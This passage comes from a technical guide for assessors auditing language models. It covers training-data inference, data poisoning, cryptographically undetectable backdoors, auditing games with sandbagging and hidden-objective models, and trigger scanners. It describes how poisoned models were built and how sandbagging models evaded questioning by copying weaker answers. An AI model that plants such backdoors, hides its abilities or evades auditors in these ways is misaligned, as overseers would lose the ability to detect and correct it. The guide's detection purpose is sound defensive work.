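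Here $D$ is the training data, $x$ the text and $f$ the resulting model. Measuring this false-positive rate would mean training the model many times without the text, which an outsider has neither the data nor the money to do. Testing the existing model on other texts does not measure it. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain article would happen to predict it well but would predict every other article poorly. Testing on the other articles would give an estimated false-positive rate of zero, when the true rate for this article is 50%.

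Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because many other people have written about him. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) reports that attacks on image classifiers often flag samples that merely resemble a training sample, so an accused provider can argue that it trained on something similar instead. Attacks also make the opposite error. When Duan and colleagues changed a few tokens in a real training text, the attacks confidently classified the altered text as unused, although a nearly exact copy of a private letter could do as much harm as an exact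 one.

Randomly chosen planted texts solve the problem of the unknown rate. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to an article before publishing it. Later, someone with score access compares the probability that the model gives to this number with the probabilities of other numbers that the site might have drawn. If the provider did not train on the number, the model has no connection with the site's random choice, and every candidate was equally likely to be the planted one. Only $k$ candidates can occupy the top $k$ places, so if $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of candidates,

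$$\mathrm{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

If the planted number ranks in the top 100 of 10,000, the false-positive rate is at most 1%, and nobody has to retrain anything.

The number must be in place before the provider collects the data, and must be obscure enough that nobody discusses it elsewhere. An assessor who arrives after training therefore can't use this test. But a company that is about to share records with a provider, on the promise that it won't train on them, can add some invented customers with random account numbers. Each one should be repeated several times, since a single copy may affect the model too little to detect.

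Watermarking is a related method that can work on text output. The owner of the data writes or rewrites text to use words from a secret, randomly chosen list slightly more often than usual, then checks whether the model's output does the same. Zhang, Das and colleagues cite work that detected a watermark when as little as 5% of the training text carried it. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 5% would be 500 billion, so this method seems better suited to the much smaller datasets used for fine-tuning.

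A security assessor does not always need proof that would convince a court. A suspicious result on a batch of customer records is a good enough reason to question the provider. The assessor should keep the threat on the list even after a clean result, because even a very good test misses most texts that appeared once in the training data.

### Extraction as positive evidence

If a model writes out a long passage word for word, that is much stronger evidence that it was trained on the passage. Suppose a model had never seen a passage but gave each of its tokens a 30% chance, which is generous. It would produce 130 tokens in a row, or about 100 words, with a probability of around $10^{-68}$. Zhang, Das and colleagues accept such extraction as sound evidence if the passage is long and unpredictable and the tester has not supplied it in the prompt. The tester should also make sure that the model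 can't look the passage up online.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) did this with four hosted models in August and September 2025, using only the models' text output. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book. The table gives the share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered in their best run with each model.

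| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Researchers recovered almost the whole text of four books, two of them still in copyright, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These were unusually favourable cases, because most of the books were already known to have been memorised by an open-weight model. Even so, most of the runs recovered 10% or less. The settings also differed between models, so the table does not fairly rank how much each one had memorised.

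GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% may reflect its safeguards more than its memorization. A provider can also lower such a figure with an output filter, without changing the model or its data. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how easily they could detect through membership inference that it was in the training data, so an assessor who can run both tests should do so.

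Extracting a passage proves that it was in the training data, but not which source it came from. The model may have learned it from a pirated copy, a licensed edition or many quotations on fan sites. The source matters in a copyright dispute, but less so for private records, because leaking them is harmful wherever they came from.

### Published test sets

Assessors can use published tests to get a known false-positive rate without planting anything. Banaei and colleagues cite a method by Oren and colleagues that uses the order of the questions. The assessor measures the probability the model assigns to the whole file in the published order and in 999 random orders. If the order is arbitrary and the model has never seen the file, the published order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring highest. The method requires an interface that scores text supplied by the user, and it will miss contamination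 if the provider shuffled or reworded the questions.

Some test questions may be easier to detect than ordinary text. Shi and colleagues found that curated mathematics, such as the school-level word problems in GSM8K, was easier to detect than the other types of data. On the largest OLMo 2 model, their best attack had an average AUC of 0.85 for the late training stage that included these problems, compared with 0.61 for the main stage. They attribute the difference to the type of data rather than the stage.

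An assessor who only needs a reliable score can write new questions as difficult as the published ones and keep them private. If the model does much worse on the new questions, its training data probably included the published ones or close copies of them, but the new score is useful even if the gap has another cause.

### What a provider can prove

A provider could let an auditor check its account of the training run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method in which the provider gives the auditor the data, the code and copies of the weights saved during training.

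Before training, the provider hashes the whole dataset and uses the result to set the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character would change the order completely, which makes it very hard to invent a different dataset later that fits the same weights. A model fits best the data it was trained on most recently, so each saved copy should do unusually well on the batch that the provider lists immediately before it. The auditor can check this with a sample of 1% of the data. If part of the training looks suspicious, the auditor repeats it and compares the resulting weights. Not counting any repeated training, the new checks take about 1.3% as much computing as the original run.

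In experiments on a small GPT-2 model, these checks exposed several kinds of forged record, including one in which the researchers had secretly added 5% computer code to a stretch of training. But the method can miss a modest amount of extra data confined to a few stretches, and Choi and colleagues say it cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, which is now a standard part of training. Even with this much disclosure, a few thousand customer records in the training data could go undetected.

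AIBoMGen, the research system that signs hashes of the datasets during training, requires much less from the provider. The hashes let an auditor confirm that a dataset the provider later hands over is the one AIBoMGen recorded. They don't reveal what the dataset contains, so someone still has to search it.

Searching the full dataset is the most direct way to show that a text is absent. Banaei and colleagues searched all 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's published data for exact matches of at least 40 words. They had to discard 156 documents they had hoped were new to the model, but the search could have missed shorter or paraphrased matches. For a closed dataset, the auditor also has to establish that the provider handed over everything.

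The table applies these methods to three common claims. In most cases a test can contradict a claim but not confirm it, so the assessor should leave the entry marked "claimed" in the record if the test finds no contradiction.

| Claim | Text-only access | Score access | Weight access | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We used no customer data" | A real or planted record in the output contradicts it; finding none proves little | A high rank for planted records contradicts it; pooled scores for a batch of records can raise suspicion | The same tests with complete scores and no outside filter; most records seen once still escape | A search of the full data, including fine-tuning data, after an auditor has checked that nothing is missing |
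| "We did not use this book" | Long, nearly exact passages show that at least those passages were in the data | Pooled scores for many passages can raise suspicion but not prove use | Extraction without an outside filter, and a closer reference if the base model is public | A search for the book and for long quotations from it |
| "We excluded the test set" | A much lower score on new questions raises suspicion | A clear preference for the published order contradicts it, if the interface scores supplied text | The same order test, whatever the interface returns | A search for the questions, their answers and reworded copies |

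## Looking for backdoors and hidden behaviour

A backdoor is harder to find than a memorised book, because the assessor usually knows neither the trigger nor what the model will do when it appears. When the training data or supplier is unknown, backdoors remain a threat even if the provider is honest, because the provider may have trained the model on planted text without noticing.

Some poisoned models have no trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that an attacker can simply teach a coding model to write insecure code, and a search for a trigger will then find nothing. Ordinary tests of the code the model writes have a fair chance of exposing this. Models that misbehave only under a condition the assessor doesn't know are harder to catch.

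### How many documents an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a poisoning attack hardly depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned. Researchers used to measure poisoning by that share. A share of 0.1% would mean 260 million tokens of planted text for a model trained on 260 billion tokens, which few attackers could get into the data. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document began like an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. This was meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish.

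The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet they needed no more poisoned documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Whether this worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

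*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a backdoor that produces gibberish is only a nuisance compared with one that steals data, and that the largest model in the experiment was much smaller than today's leading ones. A more complicated behaviour might need more documents. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from the first phase of training survives the later phases that turn a model into an assistant. A related backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. Backdoors planted later in training seem harder to remove. In Anthropic's 2024 work on "sleeper agents", its name for models with a hidden conditional behaviour, standard safety training failed to remove them.

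No one has proven that a few hundred web pages could plant a dangerous backdoor in a current model, but the idea is plausible enough that an assessor can't rule it out just because the training dataset is huge. A list of the data's sources would help little, because 250 pages would be easy to miss.

### What no search can exclude

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical search. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications, and the company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

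Their first construction uses a digital signature, the cryptographic tool that proves who wrote a message. Whoever holds a secret key can sign any message. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one. Call the main part of the application $m$ and the insignificant digits $z$. If $h$ is the honest classifier, the company delivers

$$\tilde{h}(m, z) = \begin{cases} \text{whatever the company wants} & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ h(m, z) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

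The two classifiers agree on ordinary applications because their digits practically never form a valid signature by chance. The bank could send queries for years without finding an input on which they differ. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. A company that hosts the model could put the signature check in the serving software instead of the network.

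A bank that had the weights might notice the extra components, because this construction doesn't hide them. But without the secret key, the bank still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are drawn at random and never trained. The company draws them from a distribution that looks random but has a secret pattern. Adding the secret to an input flips the network's answer. Telling the tampered weights from untampered ones would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible. A second version, for another one-hidden-layer network, relies on the assumed difficulty of a different problem.

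| What the detector has | What Goldwasser and colleagues proved | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Anyone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient detector finds | One-way functions exist |
| Weights and training data | The same, for two simple networks with random first layers | Certain lattice or statistical problems are infeasible |

These proofs are about classifiers, but there is no reason to think a language model would be easier to clear of backdoors. The proofs apply most strongly when the provider is malicious, because the provider controls everything. Someone who has only slipped documents into the training data can't choose the starting weights or add a signature check to the network. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors made by poisoning data would probably be detectable to someone with the weights. No one has extended the second proof to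 a network the size of a language model, in which all the weights change during training.

A search is therefore worth running against careless attackers and poisoned data, and it can make those threats less likely, but it can't clear a provider that the assessor has reason to distrust. Further training may not help either, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a network that ordinary training leaves unchanged. However, their second backdoor depends on the provider choosing the random numbers. Choi and colleagues' method would remove most of that freedom by using a hash of the dataset to fix the starting weights.

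### Auditing games

An auditing game is an experiment in which one group plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another group, not told what it is, tries to find it. These experiments come closest to directly measuring how much access to a model helps auditors find hidden behaviour.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way it was graded, and then to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had only the interface.

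The result is suggestive, but it comes from only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with only the interface. That team may also have been less skilled. And since the successful teams had both weights and data, the result doesn't show whether they needed the weights, the data or both.

A later game kept the team the same and changed its tools. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide their abilities in tests. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which makes the password a kind of trigger. The other three did not hide their abilities, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead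 the investigators. A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were underperforming.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could question the models and examine their internal values, but could not train them. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagging all three honest models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few correct answers. It classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

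Questioning failed because the red team had trained its models to copy the answers of a weaker model, so their mistakes looked like honest ones. It had mostly worked in an earlier trial against simpler models, where the red team made only a token effort. Reading the internal values gave better signals, but the odd habits caused false alarms. Training was the most effective method, and a single correct example from the relevant test restored the full performance of every underperforming model. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming. An assessor can accept that ambiguity when only measuring how capable a model is, but not when accusing the provider of something.

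This game involved one blue team and, counting the trial, ten models. Taylor and colleagues say plainly that it can't give detection rates.

### What text-only tools found in AuditBench

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so the game can be repeated hundreds of times. Sheshadri and colleagues gave 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours each, and trained them not to confess. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, show in almost any conversation. Others depend on the user or topic, such as giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, or slightly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. The investigating agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

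| Extra tool | Access needed | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | Text | 35.5% |
| Many fragments of raw text for the model to continue | Text, with control over the prompt format | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | Text, with control over the prompt format | 53.2% |
| Many forced openings for the model's answer | Text, with control over the prompt format | 51.6% |
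| Altering internal values to make the model more honest | Weights | 22.3% |

The last row shows the worst of the tools that needed weights. The two best beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, but none did as well overall as the three text tools in the middle of the table. This seems to contradict the results of the game run by Marks and colleagues. Access to the training data may explain much of the difference, since three of the four human teams had it and the agent never did. The agent was also bad at using its tools. When it had to write its own raw-text prompts, it never tried the tool in two thirds of the runs. The tool helped only after Sheshadri and colleagues added a second model to write the prompts. A more capable agent might get more out of every kind of access.

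The three successful tools labelled "text-only" in this table need an interface that accepts raw text or lets the caller write the start of the model's answer. An outsider with an ordinary chat window has only the access described in the first row. This difference can determine whether an evaluator finds the hidden behaviour. For the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, ordinary chat rarely worked and none of the weight-based tools helped. When the agent made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model generated fictional users who worked at Anthropic. By following this lead, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

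Results also depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained into the model. The agent did best on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, with an average success rate of 51.3% across all tools. It did worst on models trained on example conversations and then given stronger training against confessing. Its average on those was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An assessor doesn't know which kind of model they are testing. *How to train your model organism* (2026), a study of 163 models with planted biases, found that the value of weight-based tools also depended on the bias. They helped with biases about race, but one made age bias harder to find.

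Even the better figures probably overstate how well agents detect hidden behaviour. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so agents were never penalised for false alarms, and allowing ten guesses made success easier. A text-only audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

### Scanning the weights for a trigger

An assessor who has the model's weights can search for a backdoor's trigger directly. Before loading a downloaded model, the assessor should scan its files for ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide a program in these files that runs as soon as the model loads. This is a separate problem from a backdoor in the weights, and standard security software deals with it.

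*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for model weights that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or what it does. The scanner relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples used to poison them.

First, the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn. The model continues with text resembling its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. In the experiments, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.

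Second, it looks for recurring strings. It removes duplicates, groups similar outputs and keeps the fragments that appear in many of the outputs in the largest group. Biologists use the same technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.

Third, it places each candidate fragment in front of a few harmless questions and measures three things:

- **Attention.** A language model weighs how much each token should draw on the others. In a poisoned model, the rest of the prompt pays unusually little attention to the trigger, as if the model were processing the trigger separately.
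- **Entropy.** This measures how spread out the model's choices are. If ten next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 2.3. If one has a 99% chance and another 1%, it is about 0.06. A trigger that leads to a fixed reply causes a collapse of this sort.
- **Divergence.** The scanner records the model's normal answer to each question, then checks how improbable that answer becomes once the candidate is in front of it.

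It combines these into one score for each candidate $x$, averaged over the questions:

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

The constants set how much each signal counts, and a low score is suspicious.

Fourth, the scanner takes the ten lowest-scoring candidates and compares the model's answers with and without each one. It reports a backdoor if a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, or at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

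A search can sometimes expose a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often worked, and in one very small model a single vertical bar was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that alternative words set off backdoors. But in Souly and colleagues' experiments, models behaved normally when given a similar but different trigger. As Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker can probably train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, so assessors shouldn't rely on approximate triggers to reveal a backdoor.

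The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a hateful phrase when given the trigger, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the arithmetic for clean queries, a sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%. If the assessor thought beforehand that there was a 1% chance of a hateful-phrase backdoor, a clean scan would lower that to about 0.12%, given the 88% detection rate.

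This reduction applies only to backdoors like the ones in the experiment, which were favourable to the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of the 47 poisoned models themselves, by fine-tuning. For the hateful phrase, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, and training continued until the models stopped improving. A backdoor planted through 250 web pages among billions would probably leave a weaker memory.

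The scanner may also miss triggers that are topics rather than fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first assumption on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was about Harry Potter, and it wouldn't have set off the backdoor. The result is discouraging, although the test used simpler sampling than the full scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from the model's internals, already knowing what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

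Microsoft also says the scanner can't examine a model available only through an interface. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and it may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify its own model. Microsoft hasn't tried it on models that handle images or sound, and the largest model in the tests had 14 billion parameters.

An older scanner, BAIT, looks for the planted reply instead of the trigger. It assumes that a poisoned model, given the first word of that reply, will complete the rest whatever the question. So it tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and checks whether the model continues in the same way after different questions. This needs output probabilities rather than weights, so it might work through an interface that returns those probabilities and lets the caller begin the answer. It would take many queries, because a vocabulary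 of 100,000 tokens and ten questions makes a million combinations. BAIT only works for fixed replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it caught between 43% and 92% of their poisoned models, depending on the model family, and did not finish within a day on one family.

### What an outsider can compare

An assessor with text-only access can't search for an arbitrary trigger string, because the chance of hitting it is too small. But many plausible triggers are ordinary facts about the user or the task, which the assessor can vary. To test for these, the assessor gives the model the same task many times, changes one detail that should be irrelevant, and checks whether the quality of the work changes.

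*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes a test of this kind on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The test combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt, some of which said the code was for a financial institution or a company based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike ran every combination five times, producing 30,250 responses for each model, and a language model graded the security of the code. On a sample of 85 responses, it agreed with a human about which code was vulnerable 91% of the time. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model, so DeepSeek's own filters could not affect the answers, but the test used only prompts and replies.

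When the prompt had no added details, 19% of the code DeepSeek-R1 wrote was vulnerable. This rose to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. In one case, the model built a website for a Uyghur community group. The sign-up form worked, but anyone could open the administration page. Comparable requests for a football fan club produced much milder flaws.

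CrowdStrike describes the rise from 19% to 27.2% as almost 50%, though it is 43%. The sample is also modest. Each version of the prompt produced 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, against about 48 at the normal rate. Among 120 comparisons, about six would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone, and CrowdStrike doesn't say how it allowed for this. Several politically sensitive subjects had the same effect, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, but the exact size of the Tibet effect is uncertain.

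An assessor planning a similar test can calculate the sample size in advance. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% requires about 410 responses per condition, or about 1,000 if the assessor makes 120 comparisons and wants to keep the risk of any false alarm at 5%. Screening many conditions with small samples, then repeating only the suspicious ones with new tasks, needs fewer responses. The assessor should hide the detail that changed from the program that grades the answers, because the grader may have biases of its own.

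The choice of conditions matters more than the sample size, since the test can only find a difference that somebody thought to look for. It helps to ask who would gain from a hidden behaviour and what text they could get in front of the model. For a coding assistant, the list might include:

- the names of the customer, its competitors and its industry
- countries and political subjects
- the language of the request and of the comments in the code
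- dates, because a backdoor can wait for a particular year
- whether the user appears to be an employee, a member of the public or a tester

The assessor can also compare the model with others on the same prompts. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) does this statistically, treating a provider's policies as departures from how similar models behave. The result depends on the comparison models, and the method tests an existing suspicion about a chosen subject rather than finding new ones. If the model has a known public base, that base is the most useful comparison, because any new behaviour must come from later training or the service around the model.

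### Planted behaviour and side effects of training

A difference between conditions doesn't show that anyone intended it. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things. That association could then have spread to its code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike presents this as a possible explanation and had no access to the training records that could confirm it.

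The same study found that DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. This does look deliberate, but it is more likely to be a political rule than a trap for users. A customer unaware of it would still find the model unreliable.

The size of the effect gives some indication of intent. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a trigger in the small model Phi-4-mini that raised its rate of insecure code from about 15% to 88%. The change in DeepSeek-R1 was far smaller and spread over several related subjects, which fits a side effect better than a planted backdoor. But an attacker could deliberately plant a weak, imprecise backdoor to make it look accidental. A planted backdoor can also fail to stay hidden behind its trigger. In an earlier attempt by the same researchers, the poisoned models wrote vulnerable code in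 41% to 70% of cases without the trigger, and an assessor who saw only that would probably have concluded that the models were bad at security.

A model's outputs alone will seldom show whether someone deliberately trained it to behave a certain way under a certain condition. The training data might show this if they contain examples that pair the condition with the behaviour, but the provider may have collected those examples without knowing what they were.

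Vulnerable code is equally dangerous to the customer whether it is a side effect or the result of a planted backdoor, so the threat stays on the list in both cases. If it is a side effect, related subjects are worth testing, since the same association may have affected them. If it is a planted backdoor, somebody knows how to use it and may have planted others, so the assessor should look for those and stop relying on any claim that comes only from whoever had the opportunity to plant it.

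## Deciding when to ask for more access

An assessor who has run every test the current access allows will usually still have questions. Auditors disagree about how much more access would help. Casper and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that nobody can audit a model rigorously through queries alone. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, replied a few weeks later in a post on her blog, mathbabe, titled *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She had hoped to learn from the paper what she could do with more access, but she rejected all five of its objections to auditing by query.

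| Objection by Casper and colleagues | Reply by O'Neil |
|---|---|
| Testers can try only a few of the possible inputs, choose them by rules of thumb, and miss unusual failures | Her audits use all the historical records she can get, so they show how the system treated actual people |
| Testers can't study parts of the system, such as a filter, separately | An audit should decide whether something is going wrong; finding out where is a job for whoever fixes it |
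| Results can mislead, since a system may pass statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
| Explanations based on outputs alone are often unreliable | Explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm instead |
| Failures found this way give little help with repairs | Auditors who are also paid for repairs have a reason to find problems they can fix |

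Casper and colleagues expect access to a model's internals to have benefits beyond stronger attacks and fine-tuning. A tester could change the model's internal values directly, without finding an input that produces the same change. Some failures, including backdoors, may be easier to trigger this way. Internal values can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose the concern is that a model adjusts its answers to the user's politics. To show that it doesn't, a tester limited to queries can only collect examples in which it didn't. If a classifier could not tell from the internal values whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence, although a better classifier might still succeed.

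"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors should also see documents, code and data, which it calls "outside-the-box" access. Fine-tuning a large model well can depend on settings that the developer spent weeks or months choosing, so having them saves the auditor that time. The developer's own test results show which areas it has already covered, and an account of its methods may reveal shortcuts worth investigating.

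### Measured outcomes and worst cases

O'Neil is right about questions about measured results in a defined use. Suppose a hospital has used a hosted model for a year to sort referral letters by urgency, and wants to know whether the model gave some groups of patients lower priority than equally ill patients in other groups. The hospital has every letter and every decision, so it can answer the question without access to the model's weights.

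But past records are a poor guide to what an attacker will do next. If nobody has yet hidden instructions in a referral letter, a year of records can't show how the model would respond to them. A backdoor whose trigger has never appeared won't show up in the records either. Nobody can know that a model "consistently" passes when an attacker will choose the next input, so Casper and colleagues have the better argument about worst-case and concealed behaviour. Their point about separate components also matters more in security than in O'Neil's work, because a service may be safe only while its filter works.

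Access to the internals doesn't guarantee an answer. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors can escape a detector that has both the weights and the training data. In the 2025 auditing game, the only team that failed was the one without the weights or data, but in AuditBench the best tools needed only text. A general demand for "white-box access" is therefore hard to justify, and the assessor should instead ask for the specific access needed to answer each question.

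### Choosing what to ask for

The assessor can start with the threats that testing has left unresolved. For each unknown, they write down what the organisation would decide under the best plausible answer and under the worst. If the two decisions are the same, there is no reason to ask for more access. For example, if doctors will read every referral letter in full anyway, the hospital gains little from learning how often the model misjudges one.

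The assessor requests the least access that could resolve each remaining unknown. A provider can approve a small request sooner and has less to lose if something goes wrong.

| Unknown | Least access to request | What the answer may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whether earlier tests apply to the model in use | A fixed version for the length of the contract | Changes to filters or hidden prompts, unless the provider fixes those too |
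| Whether clean results conceal near misses | Log-probabilities | Bad answers whose tokens fall outside the top few |
| Whether the model or its filter refuses harmful requests | A version without filters, for the length of the test | What the model would do after further training |
| Whether a new attack could bring back suppressed abilities | Fine-tuning through the provider's own service | How hard the same result would be for someone who can only send text |
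| Whether the model internally distinguishes tests from real use | Activations for the assessor's own prompts | Whether the distinction changes its behaviour |
| Whether the provider trained on a customer's records | A search of the training records by someone both sides accept | Records that the provider left out |
| Whether an attack failed only because the testers stopped too soon | More time and a higher query limit | Attacks that nobody tried |

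Some of these requests are nearly free. A higher query limit exposes nothing that other customers can't see, and a written question about the base model takes the provider a few minutes to answer. Access that needs lawyers and engineers should be worth its price. If $p$ is the probability that the answer changes the decision, $s$ the amount that the better decision would save, and $c$ the cost of getting the answer, the request is worthwhile when

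$$ps > c.$$

Suppose the hospital spends £120,000 a year on staff who check the model's work, partly because nobody outside the provider knows how the model behaves without its filter. Testing an unfiltered version would cost £15,000, and the assessor thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the result would let the hospital halve the checking. The expected saving is 0.2 × £60,000, or £12,000 a year, so the test is worth paying for under a three-year contract but not a one-year one. The same calculation works for a result that might stop a purchase, with the avoided loss as $s$. The probability is a guess, but writing it down makes it easier for colleagues to challenge.

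### What private evidence changed

Documents can change an assessor's view even without new tests. In August 2026 Anthropic produced a report on the risks from its models, published a redacted version, and gave the internal version to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal report alone. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

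The private examples therefore left the verdict unchanged but weakened one of the reasons for it. This affects how long people can rely on the verdict. A company can improve its monitoring, but limited capabilities stop being reassuring as soon as it releases a more capable model.

METR's next review found a similar gap. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. Privately, Anthropic also gave a central estimate just below two, but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures for one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but judged it plausible that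 those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

More access can also make a reassuring conclusion firmer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR says that the depth of its access and the breadth of its analysis let it state the limits of the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

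A buyer who has seen only a summary of a provider's filter tests is in much the same position as a reader of Anthropic's public report, although none of these reviews was about a customer's security. The buyer could reasonably ask for the full results, including the failures.

### The risks to providers

Providers have good reasons to refuse some requests. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out these reasons in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, from AI companies, evaluators, government and elsewhere. The study covers only closed models. Google supported the project.

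The study rates how much each kind of access would contribute to each kind of harm. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that access.

| Access | Harms rated high |
|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Getting round the model's safeguards |
| Reading the model's internals | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| Changing the model's internals | Tampering; getting round safeguards; using the model to cause harm; access that continues after it should have ended |
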